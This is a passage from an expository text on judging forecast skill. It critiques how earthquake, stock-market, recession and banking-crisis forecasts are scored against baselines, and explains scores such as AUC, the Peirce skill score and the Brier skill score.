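The PI-based forecast had the best score more often than any other forecast, but this count depends on which forecasts were compared. Against Helmstetter's forecast alone, it scored higher in 13 cells and lower in 9. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about half the time.

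The mean score is also flawed because forecasters can raise its expected value by moving probability from less dangerous cells to more dangerous ones, even when their original forecast was correct. Because no cell can score more than 1, they do best by putting all the probability into the 22 most dangerous cells. The geometric mean, which corresponds to the logarithmic score, avoids this flaw. Wiemer and Schorlemmer's forecast drops from second place to last when ranked by the geometric mean, mainly because it gave one cell off northern California a rate about 18,000 times lower than the equal-rates forecast did.

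The hotspots can also serve as a yes-or-no forecast. They covered 637 cells, or 8.3% of the region, and Sachs and colleagues report that they included 17 of the 22 earthquake cells. But only 16 of the earthquake cells have the hotspot value in their list of scores, and their reported mean of 0.0245 also fits 16. The Peirce skill score (PSS) is 0.69 with 17 hits and 0.65 with 16. Both scores are high, but they measure skill relative to random alarms. Judging what PI contributed would require placing alarms on the 637 highest-ranked cells of Helmstetter's map and counting the hits.

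Even a count of 22 cells overstates the evidence, because many of the earthquakes were related. Seventeen of the 31 belonged to one sequence near the Mexican border, made up of a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2010, eight aftershocks and eight earlier earthquakes nearby. Another six struck near Cape Mendocino, and two more were a pair two days apart. If each group counts once, the contest included nine separate episodes.

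Later data give some support to Helmstetter's forecast. Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer (2017), in *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California*, compared it with two US Geological Survey models that rely mainly on geophysical data. They report in the abstract that it outperformed both in 2011–2015, when all three were forecasting future earthquakes, but in the introduction they report clear wins only for the other periods. They also note that Helmstetter's forecast overestimated the number of earthquakes in 2011–2015. A map can rank places well and still get the total wrong, so someone using it to set insurance premiums would need to correct the rates first.

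### Alarms in Italy

A fixed map cannot say when an earthquake is likely, but some forecasts change from day to day. Biondini and Gasperini (2023), in *Comparison between alarm-based and probability-based earthquake forecasting methods*, compared three of them on Italian earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more:

- ETAS (epidemic-type aftershock sequence) assumes that every earthquake can trigger others, which can trigger more in turn.
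- EEPAS (every earthquake a precursor according to scale) looks for the increase in smaller earthquakes that often comes before a larger one.
- FORE raises an alarm in a cell whenever an earthquake of magnitude 4.2 to 4.8 strikes there.

Biondini and Gasperini chose the alarm thresholds using the 27 target earthquakes of 1990–2011 and tested them on another 27 from 2012–2021. They left out areas with almost no earthquakes in four centuries, such as Sardinia, because including them would have raised every score. They then varied how long each alarm lasted, from seconds to ten years, to draw a Molchan diagram.

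| | ETAS | FORE | EEPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area skill score, equal weights | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Area skill score, weighted by historical rates | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Area skill score, ETAS as reference | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Earthquakes caught by the longest alarms | 25 of 27 | 22 of 27 | 14 of 27 |
| Space and time under those alarms | 53% | 14% | 21% |

The standard error of each area skill score is about 0.06. ETAS scores slightly higher in the first two rows and FORE in the third, but these differences are too small to show which model is better.

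The second row uses a mean-based baseline, because its weights come from earthquakes before 1960. The scores of ETAS and FORE hardly fall, so place-by-place averages cannot explain their success. Clustering probably explains it, because both methods raise alarms where there has just been an earthquake, and the 27 targets presumably include several from the same sequences. FORE is little more than a persistence rule, like the aftershock rule that Luen and Stark used. It is a good baseline for ETAS, which is more elaborate but showed no advantage over it.

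The way Biondini and Gasperini turned EEPAS's probabilities into alarms may have lowered its score. They kept the probability threshold fixed and varied only the duration, so cells that never reached the threshold stayed outside even the longest alarms. Even ten-year alarms missed thirteen earthquakes. If a straight line completes the curve from that point, about 0.60 of the score of 0.71 comes from the line, which doesn't reflect any ranking by EEPAS. Lowering the probability threshold would have produced a fuller curve. In earlier work by Biondini and colleagues, EEPAS did better than ETAS at medium and long range.

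A follow-up experiment shows that the choice of alarm size can decide which forecast wins. *Pseudo-prospective earthquake forecasting experiment in Italy* (Biondini, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2025) tested alarms based on the b-value, which measures how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude increases. A low b-value means relatively more large earthquakes, and some seismologists take it as a sign of high stress. The method estimates b from the latest 150 earthquakes in a cell and raises an alarm when b drops below a threshold.

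On 34 target earthquakes from 2005 to 2022, the b-value alarms did worse than ETAS and FORE when alarms covered much of the space and time, but better than ETAS when they covered less than about 2–4% of it. That range could matter to an agency that can tolerate few false alarms. However, the result depends on the few earthquakes that such small alarms caught, and the range was identified from the same test, so the result needs to be confirmed on new earthquakes.

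Different probability scores can also rank different models first. *Comparative evaluation of earthquake forecasting models* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) scored five models that forecast the number of Italian earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in the next seven days. Three were clustering models and two were weighted averages of those three. If x is the expected number in a cell and y is the actual number, the quadratic score is (x − y)² and the Poisson score is x − y ln x. Lower is better for both.

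| Model | Poisson score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| LRWA (average) | 2.69 | 0.8421 |
| LM | 2.71 | 0.8407 |
| SMA (average) | 2.73 | 0.8437 |
| FCM | 2.80 | 0.8459 |
| LG | 3.02 | 0.8465 |

Only the top two models change places. Like the Brier score, the quadratic score weights all decision thresholds equally, while the Poisson score gives threshold θ a weight of 1/θ. Brehmer and colleagues point out that practical thresholds for damaging earthquakes are very small, which seems a good reason to prefer the Poisson ranking here. They also found that several models were poorly calibrated. None of the five models is a plain map of average rates, so the table shows which clustering model did best but not how much any of them improved on past averages.

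### Where aftershocks will strike

The best-known comparison of a complex model with a simple baseline concerns where aftershocks occur. A large earthquake raises the stress on some nearby faults and lowers it on others. Coulomb forecasts, named after the friction law they use, predict more aftershocks where the stress has risen and fewer where it has fallen.

In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a deep neural network to forecast the locations of aftershocks from the stress changes. It had a much higher AUC than the standard Coulomb forecast. A year later, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo found that a logistic regression with two parameters reached about the same AUC, so the network's complexity had contributed almost nothing to its advantage over the Coulomb forecast.

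Parsons (2020), in *On the use of receiver operating character tests*, argues that the ROC test puts Coulomb forecasts at a disadvantage. Forecasts that predict only increases can't be wrong about a decrease. He built a "perfect" Coulomb forecast, with every aftershock in an area of rising stress, and compared it with a forecast of increases everywhere, which contains no information. The perfect forecast scored only slightly higher. With as few as four aftershocks in areas of falling stress, the Coulomb forecast did no better than the uninformative one.

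For example, suppose stress rises in 90% of the quiet cells, and a yes-or-no forecast gives an alarm in every cell where stress rises. If all 40 aftershocks fall in the alarm area, H is 1 and F is 0.9, so the AUC is only 0.55. If four of them fall outside, H drops to 0.9, the same as F, and the AUC is 0.5. The AUC is low even when the forecast catches every aftershock, because it predicts a decrease in only a tenth of the quiet cells. If stress fell in half the quiet cells, a forecast that caught every aftershock would have an AUC of 0.75.

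The disadvantage can also have a good reason. In the following invented example, aftershocks are more common near the fault whether stress there has risen or fallen.

| Zone | Cells | Cells with aftershocks |
|---|---|---|
| Near the fault, stress up | 100 | 12 |
| Near the fault, stress down | 100 | 4 |
| Far from the fault, little change | 800 | 4 |

The Coulomb forecast ranks the cells with rising stress first, the distant cells next and the cells with falling stress last. Its AUC is 0.68. A forecast based only on the size of the stress change, not its direction, puts all 200 nearby cells first and has an AUC of 0.81.

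Near the fault, aftershocks are three times as common where stress rises as where it falls, so the Coulomb forecast is right to rank the cells with rising stress higher. It loses because it ranks nearby cells with falling stress below distant cells, which are only one-eighth as likely to have an aftershock. Ranking the zones in the order of the table would raise the AUC to 0.83. The direction of the stress change is therefore informative, but distance from the fault accounts for most of the AUC.

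The natural baseline for aftershock locations is therefore a map of distance from the fault that broke. Any model whose output is larger near the fault will look good against the ROC diagonal, and so will distance alone. Parsons also objects that cells without earthquakes greatly outnumber those with them. Extending the test region further from the fault would inflate the AUC, as adding empty cells did for the earthquake map.

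### Nowcasting and "skill"

Rundle's group now works mainly on nowcasting, which uses small earthquakes to estimate how far a region has progressed towards its next large one. Rundle, Baughman and colleagues (2025), in *Calendar Time Local Earthquake Forecasts from Earthquake Nowcasts*, apply it to a circle of 125 km around Los Angeles. Their method has five main steps:

1. Count the earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 or more in the circle since its last earthquake of magnitude 6 or more, the Northridge earthquake of 1994. There had been 448.
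2. Draw 30 larger rectangles around the circle, and divide the record of each into cycles that run from one large earthquake to the next.
3. Keep only the cycles with at least as many small earthquakes as the circle has had.
4. Treat each small earthquake as a case. It counts as an event if a large earthquake follows within the forecast period, which they shorten for the rectangles because earthquakes are more frequent there.
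5. Draw a ROC curve for the count of small earthquakes, and use the share of correct alarms at each threshold as the forecast probability.

They call the area under the ROC curve "skill", which is confusing because the area is 0.5 when there is no skill. They report values of 0.47, 0.78, 0.86 and 0.90 when they require at least 0, 150, 300 and 448 small earthquakes per cycle, respectively, and conclude that skill improves with time since the last large earthquake.

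Much of this improvement may come from step 3. If large earthquakes struck at random, on average once every 260 small ones (close to the average in the rectangles), the count of small earthquakes would not help predict when the next large one would come. But if an analyst keeps only cycles with at least 448 small earthquakes, no large earthquake can end those cycles before the 448th small one, so the early, low-count cases are almost all certain non-events.

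For a five-year forecast, which covers about 65 small earthquakes in the circle, these certain non-events make up 60% of all non-events. An event always has a higher count than a certain non-event, and it has a higher count than one of the other non-events about 56% of the time. The AUC is therefore about 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.56 = 0.82, even with no predictability.

| Small earthquakes required | Reported AUC | AUC if large earthquakes are random |
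|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 150 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 300 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 448 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The last column assumes that the ROC curve includes all the small earthquakes in each retained cycle, as the description of the method implies. Rundle and colleagues describe the curves as one-year forecasts in one passage and five-year forecasts in another, but the random values are nearly the same for both.

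The reported values are still 0.08 to 0.11 higher in the last three rows. That difference might be real, but it depends on very few cycles. The rectangles contain between 22 and 41 cycles each, and if large earthquakes were random, only about one cycle in six would reach 448 small earthquakes. With a single cycle the AUC would always be 1, because the count rises steadily and a cycle by definition ends with a large earthquake. The 30 rectangles are also not independent tests, since each contains the smaller ones.

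The right baseline is therefore a set of simulated records with random large earthquakes, put through the same selection. Rundle and colleagues instead use the diagonal of the ROC plot. They argue that their method needs no separate test data because it has no parameters to fit. They check it against the official 30-year forecasts for Los Angeles and San Francisco. The probabilities are similar, but this does not show that either forecast is right.

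### A skill index that rewards both directions

An earlier paper from the group used a more unusual measure. Rundle, Donnellan and colleagues (2022), in *Does the Catalog of California Earthquakes, with Aftershocks Included, Contain Information*, answer their title's question with a one-word abstract, "Yes". They smoothed the monthly number of small earthquakes around Los Angeles and turned the curve upside down, so that it drops after a large earthquake and climbs as activity dies away. They then converted its AUC into an index based on R = |AUC − 0.5|:

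skill index = −100 × [R log₂ R + (1 − R) log₂(1 − R)].

The index is 0% for an AUC of 0.5 and 100% for an AUC of 0 or 1, so a curve below the diagonal counts as just as skilful as one above it.

| AUC | Skill index | ROC skill score (2·AUC − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 47% | −0.20 |
| 0.45 | 29% | −0.10 |
| 0.55 | 29% | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 47% | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 81% | 0.50 |

The index therefore has the same flaw as choosing the direction of a ranking after seeing the results. It also makes small differences between the AUC and 0.5 look large. The record had only five large earthquakes, and with five independent events, the AUC of a worthless measurement would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.10, which is enough for an index of 47%.

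Rundle and colleagues also chose the two settings of their smoothing filter to maximize the AUC on the same five earthquakes. For comparison, they made 50 random series by resampling values from the smoothed curve. These series are too easy a baseline because the real curve changes slowly, so it can match five earthquakes by luck much more easily than a series that jumps at random. Shifting the whole curve in time would have kept its slow changes. A rule based only on the time since the last large earthquake would be another useful comparison, because the curve drops after each one and then recovers.

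They generated 183 artificial earthquakes at random intervals, and a simulated version of their curve still had an AUC of 0.88. This result is less convincing than it looks, because the simulation draws the length of each interval at its start and makes the curve climb at exactly the speed needed to reach the top when the next earthquake is due. The curve is therefore built with information about when that earthquake will happen. The simulation does show that random-looking intervals are compatible with predictability, provided that something observable tracks the approach of the next earthquake. Real data are needed to test whether small earthquakes in California do so.

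### A neural network against a spatial base rate

Köhler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic and Alarm-Based Evaluation of a b-Value-Driven Deep Learning Earthquake Forecast*, used a more demanding baseline, the past frequency of earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in each 0.1° cell. Their neural network uses maps of the b-value over the previous 512 days to forecast these earthquakes each day in each cell around northern Japan. They tested it on 2020 to 2023 and continued to train it during that period, using only data available before each forecast.

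The network's raw output was far too high to use as a probability, because half its training examples were earthquakes. Köhler and colleagues therefore rescaled it using the training period. The rescaled output had an average Brier skill score (BSS) of 0.00068 against the baseline, meaning its squared error was about 0.07% smaller. In the cells that had an earthquake during the test, the average was 0.00020. Köhler and colleagues take this positive average as a sign that the network does more than lower the probabilities in quiet places.

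Even useful forecasts of rare events can have a tiny BSS. But an advantage this small could easily depend on a few earthquake sequences, and most of the training earthquakes came from the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake and its aftershocks.

The alarm results look stronger. The network's alarms caught 5.88% of the earthquakes when they covered 1% of space and time, and 15.29% when they covered 5%. The region had 125 target earthquakes in the test period, but these percentages correspond to 5 and 13 out of 85, perhaps because the network cannot make forecasts near the edge of the map. If the 85 earthquakes were independent, the probability that random alarms would do at least as well is about 0.002 at 1% coverage and 0.0003 at 5%.

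Köhler and colleagues conclude that the network also did better than purely spatial models, but the capture rates alone don't establish this. The network raises an alarm where its forecast is high relative to the cell's base rate, while alarm size is measured as a share of space and time, not of expected earthquakes. If the base-rate map placed 6% of expected earthquakes in the 1% of space and time under alarm, the network added nothing there. If the map placed only 0.5% there, the network's result is better than it looks. Weighting the alarms by the base rate would show whether the network did better than the map, without requiring new forecasts.

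Even then, the network might only be detecting aftershocks, which a fixed base rate cannot anticipate. Köhler and colleagues found that its output tended to be slightly higher for earthquakes that ETAS attributes to earlier ones. The correlation is weak, so the network is not simply reproducing ETAS, but part of its advantage over the base rate could still come from clustering. Comparing it with ETAS on the same days and cells, as in the Italian tests, would show how much of that advantage remains.

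## Market direction, recessions and financial crises

In 1981 two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reached the Peirce skill score (PSS) by asking what a stock market forecast is worth. Their forecaster states only whether stocks or riskless bonds will do better in the next period. Let p₁ be the probability of a correct forecast when stocks fail to beat bonds, and p₂ the probability of a correct forecast when they succeed. Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. I*, proved that the forecasts are worthless if p₁ + p₂ = 1 and valuable if the sum is greater than 1. If the event is "stocks do better", H is p₂ and F is 1 − p₁, so

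PSS = p₁ + p₂ − 1.

Merton got there through the theory of options. A perfect forecaster always earns the better of the two returns, which is the same as owning stocks plus a free insurance contract (a put option) that makes up the difference whenever stocks do worse than bonds. An imperfect forecaster provides part of that insurance. Let x be the stock return minus the bond return, and suppose an investor moves entirely into stocks or bonds as the forecaster advises. For a given x, the investor earns on average p₂x more than bonds if x is positive and (1 − p₁)x if it is negative. Both cases fit into one expression:

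p₂x + (p₁ + p₂ − 1) × max(−x, 0).

The first term is the return from keeping a fixed share p₂ in stocks, and the second is free insurance on a share of the portfolio equal to the PSS. A forecaster who is right in 70% of rising months and 45% of falling ones has a PSS of 0.15. Following these forecasts is like keeping 70% of the portfolio in stocks, with free insurance on 15% of the portfolio.

### Testing forecasts of direction

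Henriksson and Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. II*, turned the result into an exact test. Suppose stocks do worse than bonds in N₁ of N periods and the forecaster predicts this n times. If the forecasts are worthless, the probability that exactly x of the n predictions are right is

C(N₁, x) × C(N − N₁, n − x) / C(N, n).

The p-value is the sum of these probabilities for the observed number and every larger one. The formula needs no assumptions about the size of returns or the true values of p₁ and p₂.

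For example, suppose stocks do worse in 10 of 30 quarters, and a forecaster predicts eight bad quarters and gets five right. Then p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 17/20 and the PSS is 0.35. The p-value is 0.056, so more than seven years of fairly good forecasts fall just short of significance. If six of the eight predictions had been right, the p-value would have been 0.007.

This is a one-sided test. Forecasts whose p₁ and p₂ add up to less than 1 are useful to anyone who does the opposite, but Henriksson and Merton doubt that a forecaster skilled enough to produce them would fail to notice that they were backwards. That is reasonable for a professional forecaster with a settled method, but it doesn't apply to an analyst who screens hundreds of indicators and decides afterwards which way each one points.

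Outsiders often see only a fund's returns, not its forecasts, so testing for market timing then requires a model of how stock prices behave. Henriksson and Merton cite a 1966 study by Treynor and Mazuy that looked for signs of market timing in the annual returns of 57 mutual funds and found significant evidence in only one. With 57 funds, luck alone could easily produce one such result.

Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, proposed a test that compares the share of correct directions, P, with the share expected if forecasts and outcomes were unrelated. If s is the share of periods with a rise and q the share of "up" forecasts, the expected share is

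P* = sq + (1 − s)(1 − q).

The difference P − P* equals 2s(1 − s) × PSS, so the test and the PSS are zero together. Dividing by the standard error, in the form that the software library statsmodels uses, gives after some algebra

S = PSS × √(n·s(1 − s)/(q(1 − q))),

where n is now the number of periods. Without skill, S follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. In the 30-quarter example S is 2.04, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.02 instead of the exact 0.056. The exact test is therefore safer for short records.

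For yes-or-no forecasts, S² is the ordinary chi-squared statistic for whether two classifications are related. The tests differ when there are more categories, such as "fall", "little change" and "rise", because forecasts can then be related to outcomes without being right more often than chance. Pesaran and Timmermann's test is specifically for detecting forecasts that are right more often than chance.

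If the forecaster always says "up", q is 1 and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. R Documentation's *dac_test*, a guide to another program that runs the test, warns that it does not work for constant forecasts. Both tests also assume independent periods. 12-month forecasts issued every month break this assumption badly, because each one shares 11 months with the next.

### From direction to profit

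Granger and Pesaran relate the PSS to the economic value of forecasts in *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*. They use a decision problem with two states and two actions, like the cost-loss model, to link the Kuipers score (another name for the PSS) with the market-timing tests.

A simple version of the link compares an investor who follows the forecasts with one who keeps a fixed mix of stocks and bonds, with the same average share in stocks. Let u be the average amount by which stocks beat bonds in good months, and d the average amount by which they fall short in bad ones. The first investor's average gain over the second is

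s(1 − s) × PSS × (u + d).

If s is 0.6, u is 3.5% and d is 4%, the forecaster with a PSS of 0.15 adds 0.27% a month. The gain over staying fully in stocks is only 0.09%, because stocks earn 0.5% a month more than bonds on average and the forecaster's client holds bonds 36% of the time. If the forecasts are unrelated from month to month, the client also has to switch in 46% of months, and a trading cost of 0.2% per switch would cancel this 0.09% gain. Granger and Pesaran also ask when an investor could exploit stock market predictability after paying such costs.

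All these sums are based on the assumption in Henriksson and Merton's model that the chance of a correct forecast doesn't depend on the size of the move. To see how much this matters, suppose 100 months contain 60 rises of 3.5%, 36 falls of 2.5% and four crashes of 17.5%, all relative to bonds. The 40 falls still average 4%. Two forecasters each call 42 of the 60 rises and 18 of the 40 falls correctly.

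| Falls called correctly | PSS | Average monthly gain over holding stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 18 small falls, no crashes | 0.15 | −0.18% |
| 14 small falls, four crashes | 0.15 | +0.42% |

The first forecaster loses clients money despite a positive PSS, and the whole difference between the two forecasters comes from four months. *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* (2011) therefore recommends measures of success that account for both the sign and the size of each move. A 2005 test by Anatolyev and Gerko checks whether trading on the forecasts earns a significant excess profit. Such measures fit the investor's aim better than the PSS, but a few extreme months can dominate them.

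### The historical mean as baseline

The usual mean-based baseline in finance is the average past return. Stocks have beaten safe assets on average over long records, so this baseline nearly always forecasts "up". In the example with s = 0.6, it is right 60% of the time and has a PSS of zero. The forecaster with a PSS of 0.15 is also right 60% of the time, so accuracy alone would not distinguish someone with real information about falls from someone who never predicts one.

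Most of the research on this baseline concerns the size of returns, not their direction. Its usual measure is the out-of-sample R²,

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model)/(squared errors of the historical mean).

At each date, the analyst fits the model to earlier data only, forecasts the next return and compares the forecast with the average return up to that date. A negative R² means the historical mean was closer to the actual returns. R² has the same form as the Brier skill score, but its reference is an average that an investor could have known at the time.

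In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal and Welch tested the predictors that economists had recommended, including dividend yields, earnings-price ratios and interest rates. Earlier papers had typically reported that their variables predicted returns well in the data used to fit the models. Goyal and Welch found that none of these predictors would have helped an investor forecasting in real time to beat the historical mean.

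*A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) retested 29 variables from 26 later papers, along with the original 17, on data up to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in the data used to fit them, and half of the rest did poorly out of sample. A few still did reasonably well.

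An earlier version with data to 2020, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, lists 54 results, with some variables appearing more than once. The out-of-sample R² is negative in 38 of them. These four all looked good in the fitted data:

| Predictor | Data | R² in fitted data | R² out of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and Pruitt (2013) | Monthly | 3.8% | −2.2% |
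| Atanasov, Møller and Priestley (2020) | Quarterly | 4.3% | −1.2% |
| Investment relative to capital (Cochrane, 1991) | Quarterly | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Accruals (Hirshleifer, Hou and Teoh, 2008) | Annual | 12.8% | 16.7% |

The in-sample figures for the first three are nearly the same, so an investor could not have used them to tell which predictor would last. The results for those that did last also call for some caution, because with 54 tests a few worthless predictors should beat the mean by luck, and annual data provide few independent returns.

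A model can reduce squared error without ever predicting a fall, so a lower squared error doesn't show skill at forecasting direction. Suppose monthly stock returns exceed bond returns by 0.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5%, and a model has a true R² of 1%. If returns and forecasts are normally distributed, the model predicts a fall in only 13% of months. Its PSS is 0.035 and its accuracy is 55.0%, compared with 54.4% for always predicting a rise. Pesaran and Timmermann's S would be expected to reach 1.645, the one-sided 5% critical value, only after nearly 90 years of monthly forecasts.

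The forecaster could raise the PSS to 0.064 by forecasting "down" whenever the predicted return is below average. Accuracy would then drop to 53.2%, lower than from always forecasting "up". The two measures also conflict in Finley's tornado forecasts, but the conflict is far milder here because market falls are common.

### Eight recessions and 15,818 days

Recessions are more like the rare events in earlier sections. Lahiri and Yang (2023), in *ROC and PRC Approaches to Evaluate Recession Forecasts*, tested the yield spread, the best-known warning sign of a recession in the United States. The spread is the interest rate on ten-year government debt minus the rate on three-month debt. It is usually positive, and many investors expect a recession when it turns negative.

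Lahiri and Yang used daily spreads from January 1962 to November 2021, adjusted so that every month had 22 days. A day counts as an event if a recession begins within the next 12 months, and the forecaster raises an alarm when the spread is at or below a chosen threshold. Using the spread itself avoids fitting a model to produce probabilities. The AUC was 0.913. Their counts give these results for three thresholds:

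| Alarm threshold | Days under alarm | H | F | PSS | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 63% |
| 0.50% | 23% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 46% |
| 0.91% | 34% | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 36% |

The PSS is highest at a threshold of 0.91%, where the alarm is on for a third of the 60 years and 64% of alarm days are false alarms. Lahiri and Yang conclude that the ROC curve greatly overstates the spread's usefulness. They think low precision may explain why professional forecasters seem to use the spread so little, which other economists had found puzzling.

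The low precision is partly due to how the event is defined. An alarm 13 months before a recession counts as false, although a company planning its investments might find it useful. When Lahiri and Yang extended the window to 18 months, a threshold of 1% gave an H of 0.87 and a precision of 48%. Some of the increase in precision is automatic, because a longer window raises the base rate. In a separate article, they argue that the definition of the event should depend on the decision the forecast is for.

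The 2,104 event days also provide much less evidence than 2,104 independent cases would, because they all fall in the 12 months before one of eight recessions. Lahiri and Yang calculate standard errors for the PSS with Stephenson's formula, treating every day as an independent case, and report that all are below 0.018. For the 0.91% threshold, the formula gives 0.007. If the cases are instead eight recessions and 52 quiet years, it gives about 0.11, sixteen times as much. Even that may be too small, because the spread can stay low for several years, so neighbouring years may not be independent either.

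In *A New Way of Forecasting Recessions*, Leamer also criticizes the standard statistical model for recession forecasts for treating every observation as a separate experiment. He proposes showing the last three years of each expansion side by side so that readers can see how the final year differed. This makes it obvious how few cases there are, but readers who judge resemblance by eye may see what they hope to see.

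The best threshold is unstable for the same reason. Lahiri and Yang repeated the analysis on records ending before each recession. The threshold with the highest PSS was 0.21% in the record up to July 1989 and 0.91% in the record up to March 2000, which added one recession. Precision at the best threshold fell from 50% to 31%. A forecaster in 1989 could not have known to use the higher threshold, so the table's PSS of 0.67 is better than anyone could have expected in real time, even though the spread was available every day.

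The study compares the spread only with the no-skill line, which has an AUC of 0.5. For a single country with a constant average rate of recessions, this line is the mean-based baseline, and the spread clearly beats it. Other economic indicators are a harder test. Lahiri and Yang cite a 2021 study by Lahiri and a different Yang, L. Yang, which found that the spread had the highest AUC of the ten indicators in a widely used leading index, and about the same AUC as the whole index.

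Forecasts can also be compared with experts' probabilities. *Evaluating Probability Forecasts for GDP Declines Using Alternative Methodologies* (Lahiri and Wang, 2012) assessed the probabilities of falling output given in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters for the current quarter and the next four. Only those for the current quarter and the next two had significant skill on all the measures, and even these were poorly calibrated. A good score for the current quarter therefore doesn't mean that the same experts can predict a recession a year ahead.

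### Data that arrive late

Persistence looks like a strong baseline for recessions if the event is "the economy is in recession this month". By the official dates, 85 of the 719 months from January 1962 to November 2021 were in recession, in eight separate spells. A forecaster who always repeated the previous month's state would miss the first month of each recession and raise a false alarm in the month after it ended. This would give an H of 77/85, an F of 8/634 and a PSS of 0.89.

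Nobody could have made those forecasts, because the official dates come out late. The committee that dates US recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. A forecaster who always learned the state of the economy 12 months late and used it as the forecast would have had a PSS of only about 0.05, because most of the recessions would have ended before the forecaster started predicting them.

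Candidates can gain just as much from such hindsight. Statistical agencies revise output and employment figures, sometimes years later, and the revised figures may show a downturn that the first estimates missed. A model tested on today's data therefore has information that its user would not have had at the time. A fair test uses the figures available on each forecast date, for both the candidate and the baseline. Market interest rates avoid this problem because nobody revises them.

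### Banking crises across countries

A single country has few banking crises, so researchers usually pool many countries. Pooling creates the same problem as combining the two islands with different climates, because some countries may have crises more often than others.

In an invented record of 20 countries over 50 years, crises begin in 4% of years in ten of the countries and in 1% in the other ten, which makes 25 crises in 1,000 country-years. Ranking the countries by these rates gives an AUC of 0.65 without any information about when a crisis will happen. An early-warning model with an AUC of 0.70 would therefore improve on country averages by only 0.05.

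But the 0.65 uses crisis rates that nobody would have known in advance. A forecaster halfway through the record could have ranked the countries by whether they had a crisis in the first 25 years. Many crisis-prone countries would not have had one by then, and some stable countries would have, so the expected AUC for the second half is only about 0.56. A study that compares a model with country averages should state whether those averages use the full record or only the data available at the time of the forecast.

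Crises in different countries often happen at the same time, which reduces the evidence further. If 15 of the 25 crises struck in year 45, during a worldwide panic, and the other ten were spread evenly over the record, the calendar year alone would have an AUC of about 0.74. Any variable that rose steadily over the 50 years, such as household debt or the number of mobile phones, would do equally well. A model that includes such a variable can look impressive even though it has correctly identified only one episode.

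Long crises can inflate scores too. If each of the 25 crises lasts three years and the analyst counts every crisis year as an event, there are 75 events. A forecast that repeats the previous year's state catches 50 of them and gets a PSS of 0.64, yet it misses the start of every crisis. A better test of early warning counts only the first year of each crisis as an event and excludes the remaining crisis years.

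Machine learning models need particular care with data like these, because they are flexible enough to fit a single episode. If an analyst assigns country-years to training and test data at random, the model can fit the conditions of year 45 using a dozen countries and then "forecast" the crisis in the remaining three. Keeping whole periods together, as in block resampling, prevents this. The first 44 years contain about nine crises, probably too few to train anything much more complex than a logistic regression with one or two predictors.

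Single-country studies can have too few events for some evaluation methods. Lahiri and Yang mention Puglia and Tucker's work on neural networks and US recessions. Puglia and Tucker saw the value of precision-recall curves but did not pursue them because their sample had too few recessions.
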